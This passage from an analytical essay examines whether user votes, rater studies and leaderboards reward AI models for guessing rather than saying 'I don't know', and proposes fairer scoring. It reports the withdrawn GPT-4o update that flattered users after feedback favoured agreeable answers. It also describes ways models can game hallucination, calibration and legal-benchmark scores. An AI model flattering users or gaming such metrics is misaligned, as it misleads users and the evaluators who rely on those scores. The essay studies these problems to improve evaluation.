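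A made-up example shows how votes can mislead on factual questions when voters can't check the answers. Model A answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right. Model B gives the same answers as A to 73 of them, getting 70 right, and abstains on the other 27. On those 27, A is right 10 times and wrong 17 times. Suppose voters split evenly when the answers match. If they can't check the facts and prefer any answer to none, A wins 63.5% of the votes, a lead of nearly 100 points on the rating scale used in chess. If they look up every answer and prefer an abstention to a wrong answer, B wins 53.5%.

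### What raters reward

Studies of raters support parts of that example. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, which found that crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more, also used a regression to estimate how much different types of error lower a text's overall rating. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten types of error. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In the regression estimates, refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

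Part of the reason may be that refusals are easier to spot than factual errors. Agreement among the crowdworkers was 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a second experiment with 1,500 texts, overall quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. That doesn't prove that an assertive tone raised the quality ratings, because better answers may also sound more assured.

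These results are from 2023 and bear only indirectly on abstention. The crowdworkers marked a refusal when a model turned down a reasonable request, such as writing a product description. People who dislike such refusals may still welcome "I don't know" when they ask about an obscure date.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar problem with length. Participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Length has a similar effect on LMArena, but Steyvers and colleagues varied it deliberately, so their result is better evidence that length itself sways people.

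### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then withdrew it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how user approval contributed to the mistake.

During post-training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring responses. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

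OpenAI's checks before release also relied on users' approval. The new version did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the positive signals from users. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

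OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to let concerns about hallucination and reliability block a release even when A/B tests look good.

The episode concerned flattery, and OpenAI doesn't say that the update made the model invent more facts. The update also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the thumbs data contributed. But the same weakness affects feedback on factual answers. A user who gets a plausible but wrong date may press thumbs-up and discover the mistake a week later, if at all, while a user who gets "I don't know" is disappointed immediately. Feedback collected right after the answer will therefore record most of the disadvantage of abstaining and little of the benefit.

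### How people respond to expressed uncertainty

Hedged answers can solve Xing's problem only if people trust them less than confident answers but don't ignore them. How people treat a hedged answer depends heavily on its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
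| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Almost nobody relied on answers that began "I'm not 100% sure" and continued with "maybe", even though "I'm not 100% sure" is literally true of an answer that is 95% likely to be right. "Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean much the same, but their results differ by 32 percentage points. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between the "maybe" phrases and the rest is too large to dismiss.

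This is a problem for the proposal that models hedge instead of abstaining. The chat models in the same study produced "I'm not sure" far more often than any other expression of doubt. If users ignore every answer containing that phrase, an answer hedged this way is little more useful to them than an abstention. A developer would have to choose hedging phrases by testing how people interpret them.

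Steyvers and colleagues found that well-chosen wording does help. They recruited 301 people in the United States and showed them multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the models were right. In the second, the explanations came in three lengths and opened with wording that conveyed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were closer to its true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

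The overestimates in the first experiment may be larger than in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been too trusting. Most also lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice answers themselves, although people often ask chatbots questions for that reason.

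A better estimate of accuracy is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 participants, who answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and got more of their own answers right. They were less likely to accept its wrong answers, though some still did. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

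Kim and colleagues also found that participants had less confidence in the system when it expressed doubt in the first person. Xing could cite this as support, since people may not return to a product they trust less. But the lower trust helped the participants, because they had been trusting wrong answers too much.

A newer experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), compared a baseline with displays that attached uncertainty to single tokens, to relations between parts of the answer, or to the whole output. Participants' confidence in the model's answers was about the same in all four conditions, between 3.4 and 3.6 on a five-point scale. But those who saw token-level uncertainty agreed with the model more, and were more confident in their own final answers than those who saw it attached to relations. Detailed warnings may lead people to assume that everything unflagged is correct,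 which would be useful if the flags were accurate but harmful if they missed errors.

These experiments measure trust, agreement and accuracy over a short session. They don't test Xing's prediction, which is about whether participants would choose the same system again next month.

### Casual and high-stakes questions

Xing limits the argument mainly to consumer products. He accepts that the economics change in areas such as medical diagnosis and financial trading, where an error can do far more harm than an abstention. So he and the reformers agree about much professional use and disagree mostly about general chatbots.

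But people also ask general chatbots serious questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether the answers were accurate, up to date, consistent and balanced, and whether the chatbots communicated uncertainty and cited good sources.

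Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the most sensitive questions. However, some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Several gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers, and one chatbot stopped answering coherently.

The report's 22 questions are too few to establish an overall error rate, and Full Fact didn't test which answers users prefer. Its examples show that a chatbot can admit uncertainty and still answer. Someone in Scotland who asks about an entitlement needs a warning that the rule differs between the four nations, or that it may have changed recently. In a side-by-side vote, that warning could make the answer look longer and less decisive than one without it. A voter who gets a correct answer on Monday also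 has no way of knowing that the chatbot was wrong the day before.

Xing may well be right about casual questions. Someone settling an argument about a film may prefer a decent guess, and loses little if it is wrong. That would justify a low penalty for errors on such questions, but a benchmark should still include the number of wrong answers, because the same model will also answer the question about the entitlement.

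### The missing field data

A randomised trial in a deployed chatbot could answer much of this question. The developer would give groups of users the same model with different confidence thresholds, so that these groups differed only in how often the model abstained. Another group would get hedged answers in place of abstentions. The trial would need to run for months, because people take time to discover errors and to learn what "I don't know" means from a particular product.

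Retention alone would be a poor measure of success, since people may keep using a chatbot that misleads them. The developer would also have to check a sample of answers, record how often users asked again or looked elsewhere after an abstention, and ask them later whether the answers had turned out to be correct. It would need to report results for casual and high-stakes questions separately. If users left the cautious versions and never returned, even when they had serious questions, Xing's case would be much stronger. If satisfaction fell and then recovered as users encountered fewer errors, the short-term votes would have been misleading.

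Developers already have most of the tools they need to test how users respond to abstention. OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but its two accounts of the GPT-4o update give no figures for these measures. No developer appears to have published a trial that varies abstention and follows users over time. The closest public evidence may come from Scale AI's leaderboard, which invites people to vote in the middle of a conversation and encourages them to switch to the winner, but lets them stay with the model they had. Their decision to switch or stay provides slightly more evidence than the vote alone, but it still comes before most users could have discovered an error.

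## Whether abstention can be measured fairly

Even if users would welcome a more cautious model, developers would still need a score that can identify one, and the usual reliability measures sometimes fail to do so. A model can get an excellent hallucination rate by knowing almost nothing, or a perfect calibration error by always being wrong. Defenders of accuracy can fairly ask why a leaderboard should adopt such scores. Most of these faults are simple to fix, though some fixes need extra test runs or more careful grading.

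### When knowing more raises the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't answer correctly. Jackson and colleagues meant it to measure how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, so it makes sense to leave out right answers. If a tester added a hundred easy questions that every model answered correctly, every model's accuracy would rise but no hallucination rate would change.

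However, the rate does not measure a model's knowledge. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything has a perfect rate of 0%. In December 2026, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranked third on this measure at Artificial Analysis, with a rate of 8%. If a model with that rate answered only 5% of the questions correctly, it would give about eight wrong answers for every five right ones.

The same formula can give a stronger model a higher hallucination rate than a weaker one. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads on net score, got 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong, so its hallucination rate was about 57%. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on both counts, with about 65% right and 17% wrong, but had a lower hallucination rate of 50%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives that rate and a net score of 48, which together imply the percentages right and wrong for Opus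 5.5.

A model can even raise its rate by learning something. Suppose that, in every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one it had previously abstained on. It would still give 12 wrong answers, but out of 20 failures instead of 21, so its rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

This affects Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a prominent ranking. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. The net score is not included. For a model with Fable 5.2's results, the extra right answer would add 0.10 points to the index through accuracy and subtract 0.14 through the hallucination rate. A program that never answered would get 5 of the 15 points available from these two measures.

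The comparison between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 depends heavily on the measure used. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% hallucination rate comes from its medium reasoning setting. At its high setting, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 11%, an accuracy of 58% and a net score of 54. These figures imply between four and five wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is 46 percentage points higher, but it gave only about seven or eight more wrong answers per hundred questions, and it got 21 more right.

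To find the error penalty L at which the two models tie, take Carbon's errors as 4.5 per hundred:

79 − 12L = 58 − 4.5L

L = 21 / 7.5 = 2.8

Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be from about 2.4 to 3.4. A penalty of 2.8 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 74%. Fable 5.2 is therefore better for someone who wants an answer whenever the model is, say, 60% sure, and Carbon is better for someone who wants an answer only when the model is more than 90% sure.

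Each model's rate is also based on a different set of questions. Fable 5.2's failures are the 21% of questions that were hardest for it, whereas Carbon's 42% probably include many that Fable 5.2 could answer. A tester with the grade for each question could limit the comparison to questions that both models failed, which would be a fairer test of how they behave when they can't answer correctly.

A simpler remedy is to report wrong answers as a share of all questions, next to accuracy. This would also prevent a misunderstanding that has already occurred. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers", but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, correct and incorrect answers would add up to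 142% of the total. The 88% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, which is about 40% of all questions.

### Calibration without knowledge

Kalai and colleagues describe a model that is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence. Its Brier score and calibration error are both perfect, because the stated probability and the outcome are both 0, even though the model is useless.

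Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme case in *Know2Guess*. They tested nine models with downloadable weights on 1,080 questions, about a fifth of which had no supported answer. FLAN-T5-Base, a small older model that never abstained and got 24% of the questions right, had the lowest calibration error, at 26%. Qwen3.5-9B, the best model overall, had an error of 48%.

FLAN-T5-Base's good result probably comes from the grading program, which fills in a confidence of 50% whenever a model doesn't state one. If a model's recorded confidence is always 50% and it is right 24% of the time, its calibration error is 26 points, which matches the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the calibration errors of the two larger FLAN models to within a quarter of a point, so all three models may have left out the confidence line.

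Testers can avoid this by counting missing confidence values separately and reporting accuracy next to the calibration error. They also need a measure such as AUROC, which shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

If they want a single number, they can subtract the Brier score from accuracy. A model that has probability p of being right, and says so, then has an expected score of

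p − p(1 − p) = p²

A model scores best on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual confidence in that answer. A model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets zero, which is the appropriate score.

### Ignorance and policy refusals

Testers also have to distinguish abstentions from policy refusals. Meng and colleagues had each model label its reply as an answer, a "don't know" or a policy refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B labelled 67% of its replies as policy refusals, even though the questions were harmless ones about trivia, common sense, science and medicine.

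Qwen2.5-1.5B's result shows how much a model's evaluation depends on the grading rule, though a model that small may just have misunderstood the labels. It said "don't know" to about 19% of the questions. A tester who counted all non-answers together would have put its abstention rate at 86% and might have thought it extremely cautious. Meng and colleagues gave no credit for policy refusals, and the model finished second from last.

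Safeguards can change the scores of leading models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2. When Fable 5 refused a question, Vals AI had Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead. Together, the two models scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 56%. It lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the refusals were concentrated in a few fields.

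Neither GPQA figure measures Fable 5's knowledge of science. The 93% includes correct answers from another model, and the 56% counts blocked questions as ones Fable 5 could not answer. Excluding those questions would not fully solve the problem, since the remaining ones may be easier or harder than average.

Artificial Analysis may have a similar problem. Its net score has no penalty for refusing, so a blocked question counts the same as an honest "I don't know". Stricter safeguards could therefore improve a model's hallucination rate without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis also labels its Fable 5.2 results "Default Fallback", which suggests that a second model answered some of the questions. A separate column for policy refusals and a count of answers from the fallback model would make such results easier to interpret.

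### Graders, prompts and reasoning settings

On large tests, another language model usually grades each reply as wrong, partly right or an abstention. Jackson and colleagues tried four models as graders for AA-Omniscience and chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades matched human grading most closely. The other three, including GPT-5, matched human grading less closely, so using one of them would have changed some of the grades.

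Small grading disagreements matter most for the models with the fewest errors. At its high setting, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 48% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, or about two wrong answers per hundred questions. If a stricter grader moved just one more answer in a hundred from "partly correct" to "incorrect", Argon's hallucination rate would rise by half, from 4% to 6%. The same change would raise Fable 5.2's rate by about a twelfth, from 57% to 62%. Jackson and colleagues found that net scores barely moved over ten runs, but a consistently biased grader would give equally steady results, so repeating the test would not reveal the problem.

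The prompt can have a larger effect than the grader. Meng and colleagues gave three of their models four versions of the instructions: the standard one, a compact one, one with many separator marks, and one that asked only for an answer. They scored each model by the share of questions on which it answered correctly or, where no answer was supported, said "don't know". Changing the wording moved Llama-3-8B's score by up to 16 percentage points, while the best model scored only three points above the second best with the standard prompt.

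Reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before it answers, also matter. Carbon's hallucination rate rose from 4% at medium to 11% at high. More reasoning did not have this drawback for Fable 5.2 at its top three settings. From the lowest of the three to the highest, its accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, so its errors fell slightly, from about 13 to 12 per hundred questions.

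News reports tend to leave out these details. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis put Carbon's high setting second on hallucination rate, behind Argon. Six days later, the headline of Martindale's (2026) Tom's Hardware article, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called Carbon "least likely to hallucinate". By December that was true of Carbon's medium setting. A reader who chose the high setting because of the headline would get a model that answers more questions correctly than Argon but makes about twice as many errors.

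A tester can deal with most of these problems by publishing the full prompt and the reasoning setting, having people check a sample of the grades, and trying several wordings. If the ranking changes with the wording, the tester should report the range of results instead of a single figure.

### Different reasons to abstain

"I don't know" can be the right answer for many reasons, and the obscurity of a fact is only one of them. In 2025, researchers at Meta released AbstentionBench, whose 20 datasets include questions with false premises, missing details and outdated information. It tests whether a model declines to answer when it should, which accuracy on ordinary questions does not measure.

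Its best-known finding, which Ravikumar cites, is that extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining. This is concerning because developers have relied heavily on such training. One plausible explanation is that the training rewards models for reaching a final answer on problems that nearly always have one. But the finding concerns how models were trained, not how long they reason about each question. Fable 5.2's results suggest that reasoning longer before answering need not increase errors.

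Later results show that a model can be good at one kind of abstention and much worse at another. Two May 2026 pages on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, cover two of AbstentionBench's datasets. *Abstention on AbstentionBench BBQ* covers the social bias test in which, for example, the text doesn't show which of two people planted a bomb. *Abstention on AbstentionBench QAQA* covers questions that may rest on a false assumption. A made-up example is "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?", since she won two.

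| Model | BBQ: abstained when it should | BBQ: abstentions that were right | QAQA: abstained when it should | QAQA: abstentions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 96% | 98% | 67% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 88% | 59% | 74% |

All three models did much better on BBQ than on QAQA, probably because a careful reader can tell from the text of a BBQ question that information is missing, but has to know the facts to spot a false assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained most reliably of the three on BBQ and least reliably on QAQA.

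The percentages are consistent with samples of 100 questions per dataset, with 51 unanswerable ones in BBQ and 54 in QAQA. With samples this small, the differences between models on QAQA are uncertain, but the gap between the two datasets is too large to be due to chance. Claude got its perfect score on BBQ by abstaining on all 51 unanswerable questions, but it also abstained on 14 of the 49 that had an answer.

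Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that were stronger when a model correctly abstained than when it correctly answered. They then strengthened those patterns, and weakened the ones linked to answering, while the model read a new question. In a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, this helped most on the mathematical parts of AbstentionBench and less on MuSiQue, where a model has to combine several pieces of evidence.

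The patterns came from unanswerable mathematics problems and, unsurprisingly, worked best on mathematics. If abstention depended on a single internal signal, though, they should have worked about as well elsewhere. In a separate test with images, the method worked best when the image did not match the question or the question did not match the answer options. When the correct option was missing, ordinary methods based on the model's uncertainty remained competitive. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that different causes of unanswerability may need different controls.

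A single abstention score therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a tester could change the ranking by adding more of one kind. Reporting each kind separately, alongside results on similar answerable questions, avoids this problem. In *Know2Guess*, Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question but also on 36% of the answerable ones, while Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the answerable ones. A test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked Qwen3-8B first.

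Test-makers also have to make sure that models can't recognize unanswerable questions from their wording alone. Meng and colleagues generated theirs with a program that invented names, combined real things in unsupported ways or left out necessary information. They then trained a simple classifier that used only words and short strings of letters. It ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one 98% of the time, partly because words such as "observatory" and "composer" were more common in the invented questions. A model could use such cues to abstain without assessing whether it knows the answer, and the researchers warn against treating high abstention on these questions as proof of self-knowledge.

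### Hedged and long answers

Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained works best when each response is a single short claim. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT replied that it could stand for different things, but that one of the most common meanings was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", which is wrong. A grader should mark this reply wrong despite its cautious tone, because it hedges only about which meaning the user wants, not about whether the expansion exists.

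A real expression of doubt is harder to grade. If a model says "Probably 1937, but I'm only 60% sure" and the answer is 1936, SimpleQA's grading treats the reply the same as a confident error. A request for more context can be the most useful response to an ambiguous question, but right-or-wrong grading gives it no credit. AA-Omniscience has a separate "partly correct" grade for answers that are true but imprecise. Net score still gives these answers zero, the same as an abstention, although they would be more useful to someone who needed only a rough figure.

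To measure doubt about a single claim, the tester can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage and use the score described above, accuracy minus the Brier score. The model keeps most of the credit for a hedged answer that is correct, and loses less for a hedged error than for a confident one. This score tests only the stated percentage, so it does not show whether a phrase such as "fairly sure" would convey the same doubt to a reader.

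Long answers contain many claims, so testers such as Fan and colleagues check each claim separately. The error penalty still affects which answer scores higher. Suppose one answer makes three claims, all true, and another makes 20, two of them false. If each true claim earns 1 point and each false one loses 1, the short answer scores 3 and the long one 16. If each false claim loses 9 points, the short answer still scores 3 but the long one scores 0. A model can lower its error rate per claim by adding obvious truths, so the tester should count only claims that help to answer the question and also report the number of errors per answer.

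A stricter approach is to fail the whole document. In Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, three judges grade each piece of legal work against a list of criteria, and a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets all of them. This is sensible for a legal memo, where one invented case can discredit the rest. It also gives an agent a strong reason to leave out a doubtful citation, which could lose the whole document its credit. But a document with an invented case scores no lower than no document at all, so an agent that doubts it can do the job loses no points by submitting one anyway.

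### What a fair report would show

For short factual questions, a fair report could follow Ravikumar's proposals and show right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, with scores at several penalties. The table does this for four models on AA-Omniscience v1.1. Its other figures follow from the accuracy, net score and hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis published for each model. The third column combines abstentions with refusals and partly correct answers because the published figures do not separate them.

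| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Other | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 18% | 65 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 58 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 48 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Argon has the lowest accuracy but the highest score at a penalty of 9. Fable 5.2 leads at penalties of 0 and 1. At a penalty of 3, its score can't be distinguished from those of the two Gemini models, because rounding in the published figures could move it by about three points either way. At a penalty of 9, rounding could move it by about nine points. Opus 5.5 has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2 but scores below it at every penalty.

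These scores come from one run per model. The prompt told the models to answer only if confident but did not mention a penalty, so the last column shows how well Fable 5.2's ordinary behaviour would suit a very cautious user. It does not show how well the model could do if that user asked it to be careful. To measure that, the tester would have to rerun the questions at each penalty, using the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose.

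Testing each model at four penalties would take four runs, which is expensive for a leaderboard that covers hundreds of models. A tester could limit the extra runs to the leading models or to a random sample of the questions. Publishing the grade for every response would cost almost nothing, and readers could then compute the score at whatever penalty suits their use.

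## How leaderboards have adopted, reduced or dropped reliability scores

For more than twenty years, organisers of public tests have tried giving credit for abstention, and several have since stopped. They rarely said the idea had failed. More often, they removed the credit while redesigning a test for some other reason.

### Early question-answering contests

*A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* (Peñas and Rodrigo, 2011) traces the practice to 2001, when TREC, a series of American evaluation workshops, first let question-answering systems leave a question blank. The organisers published the percentage of questions each system answered and the share of those answers that were right, but did not combine the two. In 2002 they dropped the option and required each system to answer every question and sort its answers from most to least confident. For each position in the list, they calculated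 the share of answers up to that point that were right, and the system's score was the average of these shares. A system with two right answers and one wrong one would score 0.89 if it put the wrong one last and 0.39 if it put it first.

CLEF, a European series of contests, brought blank answers back in 2009 with a measure called c@1. If a system gets c of N questions right and leaves a blank, then

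c@1 = (c + a × c/N) / N

For each question a system leaves blank, c@1 gives credit equal to the system's accuracy over all the questions, as if it would have got that share of the blanks right. One Romanian entry got 237 of 500 questions right and 156 wrong, and left 107 blank. Its accuracy was 0.474, so its c@1 was (237 + 107 × 0.474)/500, or 0.58. Another Romanian entry got 236 right and 264 wrong, leaving none blank, so its accuracy and c@1 were both 0.47.

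Peñas and Rodrigo considered subtracting one point for each error but noted that this ranks systems exactly as if every blank earned half a point. They thought this arbitrary, because a poor system would get the same credit for a blank as a good one. They also rejected scoring only the answered questions, since a system could then answer the one question it was sure of and get a perfect score.

However, c@1 does little to discourage weak systems from guessing. A system that has left nothing blank gains by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds its overall accuracy. If that accuracy is 10%, it gains even by giving answers that are 89% likely to be wrong. The F-score has a similar fault.

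The c@1 score, which gives credit for blanks, distinguished between systems about as well as accuracy did. In an analysis of 44 entries from the 2009 contest, Peñas and Rodrigo found that c@1 separated two systems with 95% confidence in 58% of comparisons, against 55% for accuracy. CLEF also let systems submit their best guess for a question they had left blank, so the organisers could check whether leaving it blank had been the right choice. Zong and colleagues used the same check on language models many years later.

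### HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard

Stanford researchers launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in November 2022 because they thought accuracy alone was too narrow a measure. They tested 30 models on 16 core tasks and, where they could, reported seven measures: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They also reported accuracy on the 10% of questions where the model was most confident.

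The early results showed why calibration needed a column separate from accuracy. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science.

HELM Lite, released in December 2023, ranked models on accuracy and similar scores for each task and omitted the calibration column. Stanford presented it as a lighter, broader test of capabilities. HELM's method for measuring calibration needed the probability a model assigned to its answer, which several companies did not reveal, but it is unclear how much this influenced the decision to drop the column. HELM Capabilities (2025) averages one score from each of five benchmarks. All five are in Kalai and colleagues' review of ten benchmarks, of which only WildBench gave any credit for uncertainty.

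Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, launched the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 and included TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In the original version of TruthfulQA, a model writes its own answer, and "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. The leaderboard used a multiple-choice version instead. It scored each question by the share of probability the model assigned to the true options, so the model could not abstain. The scores measured resistance to misconceptions, which is part of reliability, but not whether a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

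Hugging Face dropped TruthfulQA when it rebuilt the leaderboard in June 2024. It said that the best models were approaching the ceiling on several of the old tests, and that some developers' fine-tuning data had included TruthfulQA questions. Those are good reasons to retire a set of questions, but Hugging Face did not replace it with another test of truthfulness, and none of the six new benchmarks gave credit in practice for answering "I don't know".

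### Two boards that could reward abstention but don't

Google's FACTS leaderboard is devoted to factual accuracy, though Google ranks its own models on it alongside competitors'. In the first version, from December 2024, models had to answer requests using only a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Other language models judged the responses, first disqualifying those that did not properly address the request, then checking the rest for unsupported claims. Google's researchers added the disqualification step because a model could otherwise avoid errors by saying very little.

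In December 2025, Google added tests of recall, web search and answering questions about images. The headline FACTS Score is the average accuracy across the four parts, and Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with 68.8%. Disqualifying evasive responses makes sense when the answer is in the document. But in the recall test, where a model may lack the answer, "I don't know" and an invented answer both score zero on headline accuracy.

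Humanity's Last Exam has had a calibration column since its launch in 2025, but other organisations can run the benchmark without reporting calibration. Artificial Analysis reports only accuracy for HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam, although it uses the official prompt, which includes a request for the model's confidence. Under the official instructions, the judge extracts that figure, or records 100% if the model omits it. Artificial Analysis could therefore calculate calibration errors without running the models again.

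Nobody seems to have counted how often people quote the calibration column. When Artificial Analysis announced the switch to HLE-Diamond in October 2026, it compared the leading models' accuracy, with separate figures for reasoning and knowledge, but did not mention calibration.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis went further than these boards in November 2025, when it released AA-Omniscience, whose headline metric penalises wrong answers. The company said in its launch post that every major evaluation dataset has helped perpetuate hallucination by not penalising wrong answers, which is essentially Kalai and colleagues' argument.

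The 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues chose fields that account for 44% of US wages, to avoid what they call "trivia style" knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were unclear. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

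This method makes it easy to add questions. Its acknowledged weaknesses are that the questions are all in English, many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, and GPT-5's wording might favour OpenAI's models.

The grader treats some hedged answers as abstentions. In one example from its instructions, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the right answer is Carl Ginet. An "I don't know" that also names Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities is graded "not attempted". A model can therefore offer possible answers without risking a penalty, as long as it also gives a clear "I don't know".

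The first results show how much the penalty changed the ranking. The table's shares of wrong answers and last two net scores are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
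| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first because it made fewer errors. Claude 4.5 Haiku also ranked above GPT-5, although it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly.

Jackson and colleagues worried that the penalty was too harsh, since a program that never answered would have come fourth. They suggested that a later version might deduct only half a point for an error. At that penalty, Claude 4.1 Opus would have scored about 21, GPT-5 about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, while a program that never answered would still have scored 0. Artificial Analysis has not made that change, but the best models now score far above 0.

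In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the benchmark to 3,000 questions in version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published for developers to use. It added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Net scores fell by an average of 2 points, though the median fall was 0.6. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on a new public sample had a correlation of 0.991 with scores on the private questions and differed from them by an average of 0.2 points.

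Removing easy questions serves a different purpose from removing a reliability test, because the penalty remains and the new questions leave models room to improve. But it makes scores from different versions hard to compare, as does changing the grader. Artificial Analysis replaced the original grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview in early 2026, after the older model became unavailable, and switched to GPT-5.6 Luna in August. The best net score rose from 4.8 at launch to 13 in January 2026 and 48 in October. Changes in the test may account for some of that rise, but it is too large for them to explain most of it.

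### Its weight in the Intelligence Index

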